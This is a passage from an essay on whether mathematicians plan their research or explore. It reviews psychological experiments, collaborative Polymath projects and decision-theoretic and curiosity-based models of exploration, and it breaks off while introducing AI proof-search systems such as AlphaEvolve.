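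Even a mathematician who describes a single discovery may be wrong about what caused it. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, argues that people in general make this kind of mistake. In one experiment it describes, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The solution he had in mind was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked around the room. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea came from an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

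Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own thinking often give a plausible theory of what causes such thoughts, much as an outsider would. This weakens mathematicians' testimony for every view of how research works, since they may remember a plan because they believe in method, or a flash of inspiration because they have read Poincaré.

People seem to be better at reporting that an idea came suddenly than at reporting why. Barot, Chevalier and colleagues (2024), in *Now I Get It!*, taught 56 people about geodesics, which are the straightest possible paths on a curved surface, such as the equator on a globe. Thirty-four of them (61 per cent) reported a sudden moment of understanding, and those who did tended to learn the concept better and to be able to apply it to other surfaces. Learning an existing concept is easier than inventing one, but the result gives some reason to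 trust Poincaré when he says that his idea arrived all at once on the omnibus. It does not support his claim about the cause, that nothing in his earlier thoughts had prepared the way, which is the part of his story that his manuscripts put in doubt.

### Timelines and cycles

Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician turned education researcher, recorded people solving problems. He divided each recording into periods of reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying (as listed in Savic 2015, *On Similarities and Differences Between Proving and Problem Solving*) and drew them on a timeline. In about 60 per cent of more than 100 recordings of students, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and kept at it whether or not it was working. Schoenfeld contrasted them with a mathematician working on a hard geometry problem, who spent more than half of his time making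 sense of the problem, regularly commented on how the attempt was going, and had many bad ideas but soon dropped them.

This evidence suggests that experts differ from students partly in how they judge which approaches deserve more time, which is consistent with the first view. The timeline gives much less information about where the mathematician's ideas came from. Someone can also drop a bad idea because it has already failed, without having predicted anything.

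Marilyn Carlson and Irene Bloom came closer to observing lookahead. In 2005 they described how eight research mathematicians and four doctoral candidates solved assigned problems while thinking aloud. In one problem, a square sheet of paper with an area of 3 square inches is white on the front and black on the back. Someone folds a corner towards the opposite corner until the visible area is half white and half black. The participants had to find the distance from the tip of the folded corner to the fold.

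If the folded triangle has two equal sides of length x, the black part has area x²/2. The fold removes one such triangle from the sheet and covers another, so the white part has area 3 − x². The two areas are equal when x² = 2, so the distance from the tip to the fold is x/√2 = 1 inch.

Carlson and Bloom identified four phases. The mathematicians first made sense of the problem, for example by drawing a picture and naming the unknowns. They then planned, carried out the plan and checked the result, and usually repeated these three phases several times. While planning, they often went through a smaller cycle in which they proposed an approach, imagined what would happen if they used it and decided whether to accept it. They asked themselves questions such as "Will this take me to where I want to go?"

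This is the lookahead that the planning model describes, and it is the clearest observational evidence for the first view. But Carlson and Bloom used problems that a mathematician can understand in a few minutes and solve with familiar tools. It is easier to imagine how an approach will turn out when it takes ten lines of algebra than when it may take three years and require a concept nobody has yet defined. The participants also worked without a break in an interview room, so they had no chance to have an idea while away from the problem, such as on a walk.

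Milos Savic lent nine mathematicians and five graduate students a pen that recorded their writing and speech, gave them notes on an area of algebra, and let them work wherever and whenever they liked. Six of the nine mathematicians got stuck on one theorem in the notes. It concerns a collection S whose members can be multiplied together, with the same result whatever the order or bracketing. An ideal is a part of S that contains the result whenever you multiply one of its members by anything in S. For example, the even numbers are an ideal of the whole numbers. The theorem states that if S has no ideal except itself, then S is a group. This means that S has an identity, which is a member that works like the number 1, and that every member has an inverse, which multiplies with it to give the identity.

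A topologist whom Savic calls Dr. G wrote out this theorem at 7.02 in the morning. Two minutes later he took a break for breakfast and what he called "a cold walk in the fog". At 8.07 he came back with an idea. He took a member g of S and formed gS, the set of all products of g with members of S. This is an ideal, so it must be the whole of S. He began to write that g therefore had an inverse, paused for 32 seconds and crossed everything out. An inverse makes sense only if S has an identity, which he had not shown.

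The idea from the walk was good, and he learned from the failure what was missing. Since gS is the whole of S, it contains g, so ge = g for some e. Any other member b equals gs for some s, so be = ges = gs = b, and e is the identity. gS also contains e, so g multiplied by some member gives e, and that member is the inverse of g.

Dr. G worked for more than three hours, including breaks. He went on to ask why a lack of ideals should force an identity to exist, and at one point he thought he might be able to find a counterexample. His morning fits the first view in that the theorem was his target and he used his failed attempt to find the next subgoal. It also fits the second view in that the useful idea came on a walk, although he may have been thinking about the problem deliberately the whole way.

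Savic could not tell whether a mathematician who went for a walk was planning, working unconsciously or resting. He counted every break as planning, because participants nearly always had something to try when they came back. The phase totals therefore include a good deal of planning, some of which may have been unconscious work or rest. Savic recognised this problem and proposed adding incubation as a separate phase.

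### Unexpected moves at the blackboard

Researchers can avoid the problem of classifying thoughts by recording only what people do. *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights* (Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues, 2025) is based mainly on just over four hours of film of six mathematicians working alone at blackboards on two problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A researcher who did not know the hypothesis recorded each time a mathematician's attention moved from one item on the board to another, such as from an equation to a diagram. There were 4,653 of these shifts, including those in a pilot session. Someone else noted every exclamation such as "Oh I see!" and found 24 in the main sessions.

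They measured how unexpected each shift was by its surprisal:

h = −log₂ P

Here P is the probability of the shift, estimated from the mathematician's own movements in the previous minute. A shift that was certain has a surprisal of 0, one with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3.

In one problem, the solver must show that among any twelve numbers between 1 and 12, some three are the side lengths of an acute triangle, one with every angle under 90 degrees. One mathematician drew a line to represent a range of numbers. From the line she often turned to a list of numbers, a shift with a probability of 0.44. About halfway through the session she turned instead to a triangle on the far side of the board, a shift with a probability of only 0.11. About thirty seconds later she had an insight.

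The proof depends on connecting the range with the triangle. It starts by putting the numbers in order of size. Three of them form an acute triangle exactly when the square of the largest is less than the sum of the squares of the other two. If no three of them form an acute triangle, then every square from the third onwards is at least the sum of the two before it. The first two squares are more than 1, so the third is more than 2, and the rest are more than 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89 and 144 in turn. The largest number would then be more than 12, outside the range.

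Across all the sessions, surprisal averaged 1.23 just before an insight, 1.25 just after it and 1.07 at other times. The rise began more than two minutes before the mathematician said anything. Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical insights as novel connections*, had already found in the same films that new items made up 3.5 per cent of the mathematicians' interactions with the board in the minute before an insight, compared with 7.4 per cent when no insight was near. So just before an insight, the mathematicians were mostly making new connections between things they had already written.

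This fits Poincaré's belief that discovery means connecting known facts that nobody had thought were related. But he thought the combining happened unconsciously, whereas here some of it happened on the blackboard. Tabatabaeian and colleagues leave the cause open. Frustration may make a person less attached to their first idea, or they may happen to look at two things at once. They may also decide that the approach has failed and deliberately look for new connections, which would be a kind of strategy.

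The effect is also small. The typical probability of a shift, converted back from surprisal, fell from about 48 per cent to about 43 per cent. Although surprisal rose before the average insight, an onlooker might not be able to predict one, because mathematicians may often become erratic without having an insight. An exclamation shows only that someone felt they had understood, and they could have been wrong. The 2022 paper describes the people in the films as completing their doctorates, so they were skilled but did not have long research careers.

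### Breaks and sudden solutions

On the second view, ideas keep combining while a person does something else, so people who take a break from a problem should do better than people who spend as long on it without one. Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether they do. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the results of many experiments and found that breaks help. They help more with tasks that have many acceptable answers, such as listing uses for a brick, than with puzzles that have one solution. The benefit was larger when people had first worked on the problem for longer, which agrees with Poincaré's insistence on days of voluntary effort. It was smaller when a demanding task filled the break.

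Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, analysed 195 results from 52 studies of creative tasks. On average, a break improved performance by 0.393 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who had a break would outscore someone who had not about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if breaks made no difference. This advantage is much smaller than stories of famous discoveries suggest. The experiments may understate it, because their breaks tend to last minutes and Poincaré's lasted days or months.

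A break may also help just by letting people forget a bad approach. In *Alternating Incubation Effects in the Generation of Category Exemplars*, Smith, Gerkens and Angello tested this by asking people to list members of two categories. People who alternated between the categories produced more answers, and more unusual ones, than people who finished one list before starting the other. Each switch gave them a chance to forget the line of thought they were stuck in. The effect appeared in two experiments but not in one that used birds and clothing as the categories.

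Some psychologists have made a bolder claim, that people choose better between complicated options after a few minutes of distraction than after deliberating. *On making the right choice* reports an attempt to reproduce this effect with 399 participants, under the conditions thought most likely to produce it. The effect did not appear, and earlier reports of it came only from studies with small samples. The experiment was about choices such as which product to buy, not about finding ideas, so it is not evidence against incubation. But it gives no support to anyone who defends the first view by proposing that mathematicians compare their options unconsciously.

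Physicists resemble mathematicians more than the students in most of these experiments do. Gable and colleagues (2019) asked physicists and professional writers to report their most creative idea of each day and what they had been doing when it came. About a fifth of the ideas came while the participants were neither working nor thinking about the subject. Participants rated these ideas as no more creative than the others, but more often described them as getting past an obstacle. The daily reports avoid much of the bias in the classic stories. They also suggest that most good ideas come while people are working or at least thinking about the problem.

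In experiments published in 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people working on problems to rate, every 15 seconds, how close they felt to a solution. Some of the problems were routine algebra, and others were puzzles that depend on one insight. In one puzzle, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the task is to find the day on which they cover half of it (day 59). People's ratings rose steadily on the algebra, but on the puzzles they stayed low until just before people had the answer. In earlier work, Metcalfe had found that people whose ratings did rise steadily on a puzzle of this kind were more likely to be about to give a wrong answer.

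These results suggest that the "nose" for progress that Gowers described works for problems people can solve in steps and fails for problems that depend on a single idea. If research depends on such ideas, mathematicians cannot forecast its most important steps. But a puzzle with only one step has no halfway point at which anyone could feel closer to the answer, whereas a long proof has many. Metcalfe and Wiebe's participants were also not experts, and experts may sense progress better.

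*Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* reviews experiments with anagrams, picture puzzles and magic tricks in which solutions that came as sudden insights were more often correct than others. This makes Poincaré's feeling of certainty more reasonable, though he admitted it had sometimes misled him.

Lookahead may even help cause insights. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* describes a debate about puzzles such as the nine-dot problem, in which people must join a three-by-three square of dots with four connected straight lines. Most people fail because they assume the lines must stay inside the square. On one theory, people who solve it drop this assumption unconsciously. On another, they consciously monitor their progress and realise that the usual moves will not get them to the goal. For example, lines along three sides of the square cover seven dots, and a fourth line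 inside it can reach only one of the remaining two. Someone who foresees this has a reason to look for another approach, though the idea of going outside the square would still be a surprise.

### Solving problems in public

In 2009 Gowers asked whether large groups of mathematicians could solve a problem together online, and he and Tao started a series of projects called Polymath to find out. Anyone could contribute, and the rules encouraged people to post small, unfinished thoughts. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) quotes Gowers's remark that the result was possibly the first full record of how people solved a serious research problem, including the dead ends.

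The first project concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about strings of symbols such as 1, 2 and 3. Three strings form a line if they agree in some positions and, in all the others, the first has only 1s, the second only 2s and the third only 3s, as in 121, 222 and 323. The theorem is that once the strings are long enough, any set containing a fixed share of them contains a line. Mathematicians had already proved it using ergodic theory, but Gowers wanted a more elementary proof. Nielsen, in *update on the polymath project*, counted nearly 300 substantive mathematical comments from about 14 people in the first week.

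Within about six weeks they had essentially found a proof. Gowers had initially proposed an approach modelled on a known result about triangles in graphs, but the proof that emerged followed a different strategy. The goal stayed the same while the plan changed, as happened with Wiles. The record supports the first view to that extent. It was written at the time, but it leaves out whatever people thought and did not post. The contributors also already knew that the theorem was true, which helps a great deal in finding a proof.

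Smaller projects, called Mini-Polymath, used problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Martin and Pease analysed the third, in which 27 people solved a problem in 74 minutes. The problem concerns a finite set of points, no three on a line. A straight line through one point turns clockwise about it until it meets another point, then turns about that one, and so on for ever. The task is to show that the starting point and the line's initial direction can be chosen so that the line turns about every point infinitely often.

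When the number of points is odd, one solution starts with a line through one point that has equally many of the other points on each side. The two sides stay equal whenever the line changes pivot. In any direction, only one line through a point of the set divides the others equally. Every point has such a line in some direction, because the two sides swap when a line through the point makes a half-turn. The moving line takes every direction in each half-turn, so it must pass through every point. An even number of points needs only a slight adjustment. Nothing in the problem statement suggests counting the points on each side.

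Martin and Pease sorted the 174 comments by their main activity. The largest group, 33 per cent, gave examples. Another 20 per cent made conjectures, 14 per cent dealt with strategies for the proof and 10 per cent introduced concepts. The remaining 23 per cent were clarifications, cross-references and friendly remarks.

Working through an example helped participants discover that they had misread the question. The example was a triangle with a fourth point in its centre. One participant argued that the line would go round the corners and never return to the centre, and another replied that it would alternate between the centre and the corners. The process is called a windmill in the problem, and several people had imagined a sail that sticks out on only one side of the pivot.

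So people with a definite goal, a known solution and little time still made more comments about examples than about strategies for a proof. This fits the third view, but all the examples were used toward proving a theorem that someone else had chosen, so they were also a means to a goal. The percentages don't show which view is right, because Martin and Pease classified comments by their content, and a person may post an example out of curiosity or as part of a plan.

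A later study, *Automating "human-like" example-use in mathematics* (Pease and Martin, 2018), looked more closely at the purposes of examples. Pease and Martin coded the first 160 comments of the first Mini-Polymath, whose problem was about a grasshopper that has to reach the end of a line without landing on certain points. Participants very often put forward possible cases to explore a conjecture. They used counterexamples when explaining errors and developing proofs, and brought up worst cases when discussing proof strategies. Someone who picks the worst case is choosing an example for what it will reveal about a strategy, which requires at least a little foresight.

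Martin and Pease also sampled MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians ask each other questions that come up in their research. In 36 per cent of the questions, the mathematician wanted to know whether or when some statement is true. In another 28 per cent, they described an object or phenomenon and asked what was known about it. A mathematician might ask the first kind of question to test a lemma and the second to understand something they have come across, so the sample contains some evidence of both directed search and exploration. However, mathematicians probably post only questions that somebody else could answer quickly, and Martin and Pease saw little work on forming new concepts there.

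### What mathematicians say they spend their time on

The best recent information about ordinary research comes from interviews. For *The Social Proof*, an interviewer spoke to 30 mathematicians during 2025, from doctoral students to emeritus professors, in fields from probability to algebraic geometry. The interviewer asked mostly about particular occasions, such as the last time they started a new problem, where they began and what they did next. This avoids some of the trouble with famous quotations, because people usually remember what they did last month better than they can say how mathematicians think.

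The interviewer concluded that proving is only a small part of the job. Mathematicians spend most of their time searching, testing ideas, talking to people, reading, translating between notations and deciding what is worth pursuing. New work was more likely to start with a remark in a seminar or a conversation in a corridor than with a systematic search, which was rare. Julien Sabin, of the University of Rennes, said that two people at a blackboard "can go much further than one alone". Olivier Dudas, in Marseille, said that ideas could "marinate in your head for weeks or even months" before he saw what they were good for.

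Dudas also described a search that was directed but that no one could have planned in detail. He had joined a research group outside his speciality, and he and a postdoctoral colleague were trying to extend a result that held for one family of groups. When the attempt failed, the colleague suggested replacing the part that did not work with the theta correspondence. Keyword searches for it found nothing useful, and the papers used unfamiliar notation, so Dudas had to translate them into his own language and reconstruct the arguments. They would never have found one essential reference if they had not already known exactly what to look for.

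These accounts fit the second and third views better than the set problems do. In them, chance remarks start projects, ideas take months to mature, and mathematicians read a great deal before they have anything to prove. But the interviews are self-reports, and nobody timed these activities. Many of the questions were about software, searching the literature and keeping notes, so it is not surprising that these topics came up often in the answers.

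If mathematicians plan years ahead, the planning would appear in how they decide what is worth pursuing. An experimenter who sets a problem has already made that decision for the participants. Carlson and Bloom watched people judge whether an approach would solve a problem about folded paper, but no one has recorded a mathematician taking up and giving up subjects over several years, and asked at each choice what they expected to learn.

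## Whether exploration is itself a kind of planning

Someone who believes that mathematicians plan could reply to Thurston and Atiyah that exploration is part of planning. A mathematician who spends months on examples with no theorem in view may be finding out which theorems are within reach, and that may be the best use of those months. If so, exploration is a way to plan when the mathematician doesn't yet know enough to pick a target. Decision theorists can calculate when exploration is worthwhile.

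### What a month of examples is worth

Suppose a mathematician has twelve months for a problem and time to pursue only one method. Method A has an even chance of suiting the problem. It succeeds with probability 0.4 if it suits and never works otherwise. Method B succeeds with probability 0.15 whether or not A suits. Going straight to A therefore has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 chance of success, which is better than B's.

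Now suppose that a month of working through examples would reveal whether A suits. The mathematician would then use A if it does and B if it doesn't, which gives

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.275.

Looking at examples takes one of the twelve months. If the chance of success shrinks in proportion to the time left, it becomes 0.275 × 11/12, or about 0.25. That is still higher than 0.20, so the mathematician should look at examples first.

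The value of information is how much someone can expect a later choice to improve because of what they learn first. Here it is 0.075 before counting the lost month and about 0.05 after. The examples would still be worth doing if they took three months, but not four.

A month of examples has this value only because it could change what the mathematician does next. If method B did not exist, the mathematician would try A whatever the examples showed, and the lost month would lower the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.18. The examples also have to be fairly reliable. If they were right about A only 70 per cent of the time, the chance of success would be (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.15) × 11/12, or just under 0.20, and the mathematician would do about as well without them.

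Some real exploration probably consists of studying a problem before choosing a method. Schoenfeld recorded a mathematician who worked this way, as well as students who started on their first approach right away and stuck to it.

### Findings that are not on the list

To do this calculation, the mathematician must list in advance everything they could learn that month. The list above has two entries: A suits, or it doesn't. But the examples might instead suggest a new concept, and with it a method nobody has thought of.

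A defender of planning can add an entry for "something else". Say there is a 5 per cent chance of finding an unknown method that succeeds with probability 0.6. The month of examples then gives (0.95 × 0.275 + 0.05 × 0.6) × 11/12, or about 0.27. The mathematician now has a slightly better reason to explore, but still no idea which examples to study, because the new entry doesn't describe what they are looking for. The two new numbers are also little more than guesses, based at best on memories of how often earlier months of exploring led to something unexpected.

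Economists and computer scientists call a person unaware of an option when it is missing from their list of options, rather than listed with an uncertain result. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) models someone who knows that their list may be incomplete. It starts from a standard model of decisions, in which an agent chooses actions that lead to rewards with certain probabilities, and adds an action called "explore", whose only possible effect is to put a new action on the agent's list. One of the paper's examples is a mathematician looking for new proof techniques. Someone who wants to prove that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, knows that the missing action would bring a high reward, but not what the action is.

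In this model, success depends on how the chance of discovery changes as the search goes on. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone has a better chance with each place they rule out. With a proof, Halpern and colleagues expect the chance to fall, since every failure makes it more likely that no proof exists. In one of their examples, the chance of success on attempt number t is 1/(t + 1)², so it is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The chance of failing every time up to attempt t is

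(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)).

The chance of not having found the action is 3/4 after one attempt, 2/3 after two and about 0.505 after 100. It stays above 1/2 however many attempts someone makes, even though they know that the action exists and exactly what it is worth.

Suppose instead that the chance falls more slowly, as 1/(t + 1). The chance that the first t attempts all fail is then also 1/(t + 1), which is 1 in 100 after 99 attempts, so someone who keeps searching is almost certain to succeed. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the chances add up to infinity over endless attempts, some strategy can guarantee a result close to the best possible one, although it may take an extremely long time. No strategy can guarantee this if the sum is finite.

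This model partly supports the defender, because it treats exploring as an action that an agent chooses for its expected results. But the agent plans only whether to explore and when to stop. Halpern and colleagues deliberately leave out what happens during exploration, so a new action is simply added to the agent's options with a certain probability. Similarly, Poincaré could have planned the days of effort before his omnibus ride, but not the idea itself. The agent also has to know the chances of discovery beforehand, and a mathematician working on a problem that everyone has failed to solve has very little evidence for estimating them.

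### Choosing what to think about

Thinking takes time, so a planner should also ask which thoughts are worth having. The decision theorist Ronald Howard worked out the value of information from outside sources, such as a survey or a test. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) extends his idea to information that people or machines get by thinking. It builds on work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated each piece of thinking as an action that carries a penalty. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that they defined the value of a computation as its expected improvement to the eventual decision, minus the penalty for computing, assuming the thinker also chooses well from then on. The thinker should stop and act once no further computation has a positive value.

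If mathematicians first worked out the best sequence of thoughts to have, even their choice of what to think about would be planned. But finding that sequence is usually harder than solving the original problem, and Russell and Wefald recognised that nobody can do it exactly in practice. Mathematicians would also have to decide how long to spend looking for it. At some point, anyone with limited time has to think a thought without first working out whether it is worth thinking, so planning cannot explain every step of anyone's thinking.

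Programs that choose their own computations often use a short-sighted rule, which considers only the immediate benefit of the next computation. This can work better than not choosing at all, but it undervalues work whose benefits come late. Suppose it takes a full month of working through examples to learn whether method A suits a problem, and the first two weeks reveal nothing. Someone following the rule would see no benefit in those two weeks and would go straight to A. Mathematicians often spend months learning a theory before they can use it, so they can't always be following this rule.

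In the 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the inventors of the Logic Theorist, proposed that people with limited time decide what would be good enough, examine options one at a time and take the first that qualifies, rather than looking for the best. If nothing qualifies, they lower their standard. Simon called this satisficing. A mathematician who satisfices would pursue the first lemma that looked promising enough, without considering what others there might be. They would still need a rough forecast for that lemma, but they would not rank it against alternatives, which is part of the planning model. Satisficing is also easier to combine with unawareness of some options, because people can recognise a good enough option without a complete list.

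### Following what is interesting

An explorer might manage without forecasts by noticing where they are learning and staying there. Schmidhuber (2008) proposes in *Driven by Compression Progress* that people find something interesting while they are discovering how to describe it more briefly. For example, adding up the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on gives the running totals 1, 4, 9, 16. Writing out the first thousand totals takes 5,543 digits, but someone who notices that they are the square numbers can write "n² for n from 1 to 1,000" instead.

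For Schmidhuber, data D are beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while their beauty B is increasing:

I(D) ∝ ∂B(D)/∂t

So the totals are interesting when someone notices the squares, and afterwards they are still beautiful but no longer interesting. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to learn about it, and random static is boring because nobody can learn to predict it. Novelty search could keep pursuing static, because static is always new. Schmidhuber thinks the drive to learn new patterns motivates babies, comedians and pure mathematicians.

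Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues used a similar signal, called learning progress, to guide robots. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) say in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that agents should keep exploring where they are improving quickly and ignore options where they have made no progress. Suppose a mathematician is guessing how three families of examples will behave. Over a week, their accuracy rises from 50 to 70 per cent on the first family and from 95 to 96 per cent on the second, and stays at 50 per cent on the third. Under this rule, they should stay with the first family, and they need no opinion about where it will lead.

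Chartouny and colleagues argue that the size of a change should count, whether it is for better or worse. This could matter in mathematics, where a counterexample that breaks a pattern makes a mathematician's guesses worse for a while. An explorer who cared only about improvement would abandon the problem just when something surprising had turned up.

Some evidence suggests that people explore in roughly this way. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues let people choose freely among learning activities and concluded that they keep track of their progress. They describe such signals as heuristics that take little computation and stop people from labouring over things they can't learn. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), Francesco Poli and colleagues gave 102 four-year-olds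 a touchscreen game in which characters hid in partly predictable places. The children could switch characters whenever they liked, and they tended to choose ones that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Those who cared more about progress also learned better. The children seem very unlikely to have been calculating the value of information, though learning where a character hides is also very different from research.

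Explorers still use forecasts when they decide where to go next. In another experiment, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that people stayed in one environment while they were learning fast there. When they left, they chose the next one partly by how much they expected to learn in it. Schmidhuber's artificial agents also choose the actions that they predict will bring the most learning progress. Such an agent is planning, but it forecasts its own learning and may have no goal of proving a particular theorem or changing the outside world.

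Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that explorers must forecast because they have to commit effort before they know what they will learn. The computation needed to find the best choice grows exponentially with the number of steps they look ahead, so they need a shortcut. Herrmann and Schmidhuber studied an idealised explorer, a computer that searches for shorter and shorter descriptions of some data, and proved that its chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. This explorer can therefore forecast fairly well using only the time since its last breakthrough.

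In the model of Halpern and colleagues, if an agent's chance of solving a problem falls exponentially as it keeps working, the chances add up to a finite total, so the agent might work forever without solving it. If mathematics were like this, mathematicians should leave a problem soon after they stop making progress. But Wiles spent about a year failing to repair the gap in his proof before he found the idea that completed it, so mathematicians who followed this rule would sometimes leave too early.

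Curiosity also seems unaffected by effort, which a planner would weigh against what could be learned. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expect an answer to take doesn't change how curious they are about it. Other studies it reviews suggest that people become curious when they think they are about to learn something. In the case of methods A and B, a person guided only by curiosity would consider what the examples could teach them but not the lost month. People may still consider the effort when deciding whether to act on their curiosity.

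Schmidhuber explains such a drive by arguing that an agent with unlimited computing power could work out when exploring is useful, but a limited agent that rarely gets rewards from outside does better with curiosity built in. If he is right, curiosity often leads mathematicians to do what a good planner would have recommended, even though they did not plan it.

A program that explores mathematics needs a similar drive, or it will produce too many dull theorems, as Wang's did. *Compression is all you need* (2026) proposes a measure called taste, which is high where definitions make statements much shorter. A program could track average taste as it moved between regions of mathematics. A second measure, called interest, is high for theorems with short statements and long proofs, but it is also high for endless families of nearly identical curiosities. *Learning Interestingness in Automated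 Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to invent such measures. In elementary number theory and the study of finite fields, these measures led a program to new concepts much more effectively than measures written by hand.

When mathematicians judge a theorem interesting, they do not seem to be mainly forecasting how useful it will be. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) provides some evidence for this from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Gangloff looked at which theorems people had marked as main results, put on lists of important theorems or given names. A statistical model then compared pairs of theorems, only one of which had been singled out in these ways. It ranked that theorem higher in 78 to 83 per cent of pairs when given only the statement, the proof and what the proof relied on, and in 58 to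 63 per cent when given only how much later theorems used each one. Adding later use to the information about the statement and proof made almost no difference. However, later use in Mathlib shows what people needed to build the library, which may differ from what helped them do research.

### Observations that would count against planning

A defender of planning can now describe almost any behaviour as planning. A mathematician who pursues a theorem is planning to prove it, one who wanders is gathering information, and one who wanders without expecting to use the information is planning to learn. Arbital extends the idea to things that only act as if they had forecast the results, such as a rat that repeats the turns that once led it to food, or a butterfly, whose ancestors' genes survived because they led to more butterflies. If mathematicians plan only in the sense that butterflies do,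 then it is true that they plan, but we learn nothing from this about how they think.

The same entry contains the beginnings of a test for planning, which is whether something changes its approach when that approach stops producing the outcome. Natural selection shaped human desires in ways that used to lead to children, but it did not react when people started using birth control. A planner that wanted more children would have. The same test distinguishes a driver who knows the map from one who has memorised the turns. To apply it to mathematicians, we must also state their supposed goal beforehand. Otherwise someone defending the view that exploration is planning can always find a goal that fits, such as enjoying the exploration itself.

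Failing to return to a target once it comes within reach would count against planning. If a mathematician gets stuck on a theorem, drifts to a neighbouring question, and doesn't go back after hearing that a colleague has removed the obstacle, the theorem was probably not guiding their work, unless they have found something better to do or learned that it is less valuable than they thought. Abandoning a problem is much weaker evidence, because a sensible planner gives up when the chances look poor. Wiles put Fermat's theorem aside as a student and returned to it as soon as Ribet had opened a route, as a planner would. Atiyah, by his own account, had no particular target to return to.

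Another sign that exploration is not planning would be a failure to change course when the expected payoff changes. The migration of many Soviet mathematicians to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed allowed a test of this. Borjas and Doran found in *Cognitive Mobility* that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received large numbers of the newcomers. They conclude that crowding in those fields mattered more than the chance to learn from the newcomers.

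American mathematicians responded to payoffs when choosing their fields, as the planning view predicts, but it is less clear how individuals made the choice. Some may have foreseen years of tough competition. Others may just have noticed that somebody else kept solving their problems first, which requires no forecast. The payoffs probably included jobs and publications, so some of the planning may have been about careers rather than mathematics. Competition also led mathematicians to leave foliations, where Thurston was proving the theorems too quickly.

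Dull stretches can help distinguish a planner from someone who follows learning progress. Someone who follows learning progress leaves when they stop learning, while a planner stays if they expect the work to be useful later. Dudas worked through papers in unfamiliar notation because he needed them for a result he was trying to extend. His doing so is easier to explain if he was thinking ahead to that result than if he was only curious.

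Exploration gathers information for a plan only if some possible finding could change what the mathematician does next. Someone could test this by asking mathematicians, before they start on a set of examples, what they might discover and what they would do in each case. If they could name no finding that would change their next step, they would not be planning in this sense, even if the examples proved useful. If they answered only that something might turn up, they would be planning to explore, as in the model of Halpern and colleagues, with no plan for what to find.

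### Wandering in a field that steers

Mathematicians who have no plan of their own may still get direction from their field, through prizes, seminars and lists of open problems. Poincaré took up differential equations in 1880 because the Academy had offered a prize. Atiyah picked up his questions by talking to other mathematicians, and interviewees for *The Social Proof* also traced new work to seminars and conversations.

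Mathematicians' tastes may do the same, because they are largely shared. Gangloff asked how well a single set of preferences could replace the separate preferences of the people who mark, list and name theorems in Mathlib. The single set kept between 91 and 99 per cent of the separate sets' above-chance accuracy. Subfields such as algebra and probability did not appear to have distinct preferences. Individual authors did, and these were stable from one half of an author's papers to the other, but they were small compared with what everyone shared. A mathematician who follows only their own curiosity will therefore often work on what colleagues would have chosen for them. This agreement may come from mathematicians' training as much as from the mathematics.

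A mathematical field may develop without a plan. No one in it forecasts where the whole subject will go, and it may work more like natural selection, with successful topics attracting students and jobs while others fade. Taniyama and Shimura, for example, were exploring, and only later mathematicians could use their work as a step towards proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The history of the theorem looks planned in retrospect because each piece was ready when the next person needed it.

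A university or funding body can still plan for exploration that the mathematicians themselves have not planned. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming across a missing concept. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The institution paying their salaries can therefore reasonably expect someone to find the concept, even though no individual mathematician can expect to.

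The calculation fails if the mathematicians all look in the same places. In the extreme case, where they succeed or fail together, the probability is only 1 in 1,000. Shared taste helps a field focus on what its members consider worthwhile, but it also makes their chances of success less independent. Small differences in taste between mathematicians may therefore matter more for finding new concepts than their size suggests.

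## How AI systems find proofs, compared with the human accounts

In 2025 and 2026 AI systems solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Most of these systems are language models trained on human mathematics, so any human habits they show may be copied from it. But they make some comparisons easier because, unlike with Poincaré, a company can give one model thousands of problems, time its attempts and count its failures.

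### Candidates and a score

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is probably the closest thing to a working version of Poincaré's theory of invention. One of its early problems was to pack 11 regular hexagons with side length 1 into the smallest possible larger regular hexagon. A language model writes a short program that produces an arrangement. A second program checks that no hexagons overlap and scores the arrangement by the side length of the larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve keeps the better programs, gives a few of them to the language model to improve, and repeats the process. After many rounds, it reduced the side length from the previous best of 3.943 to 3.931.

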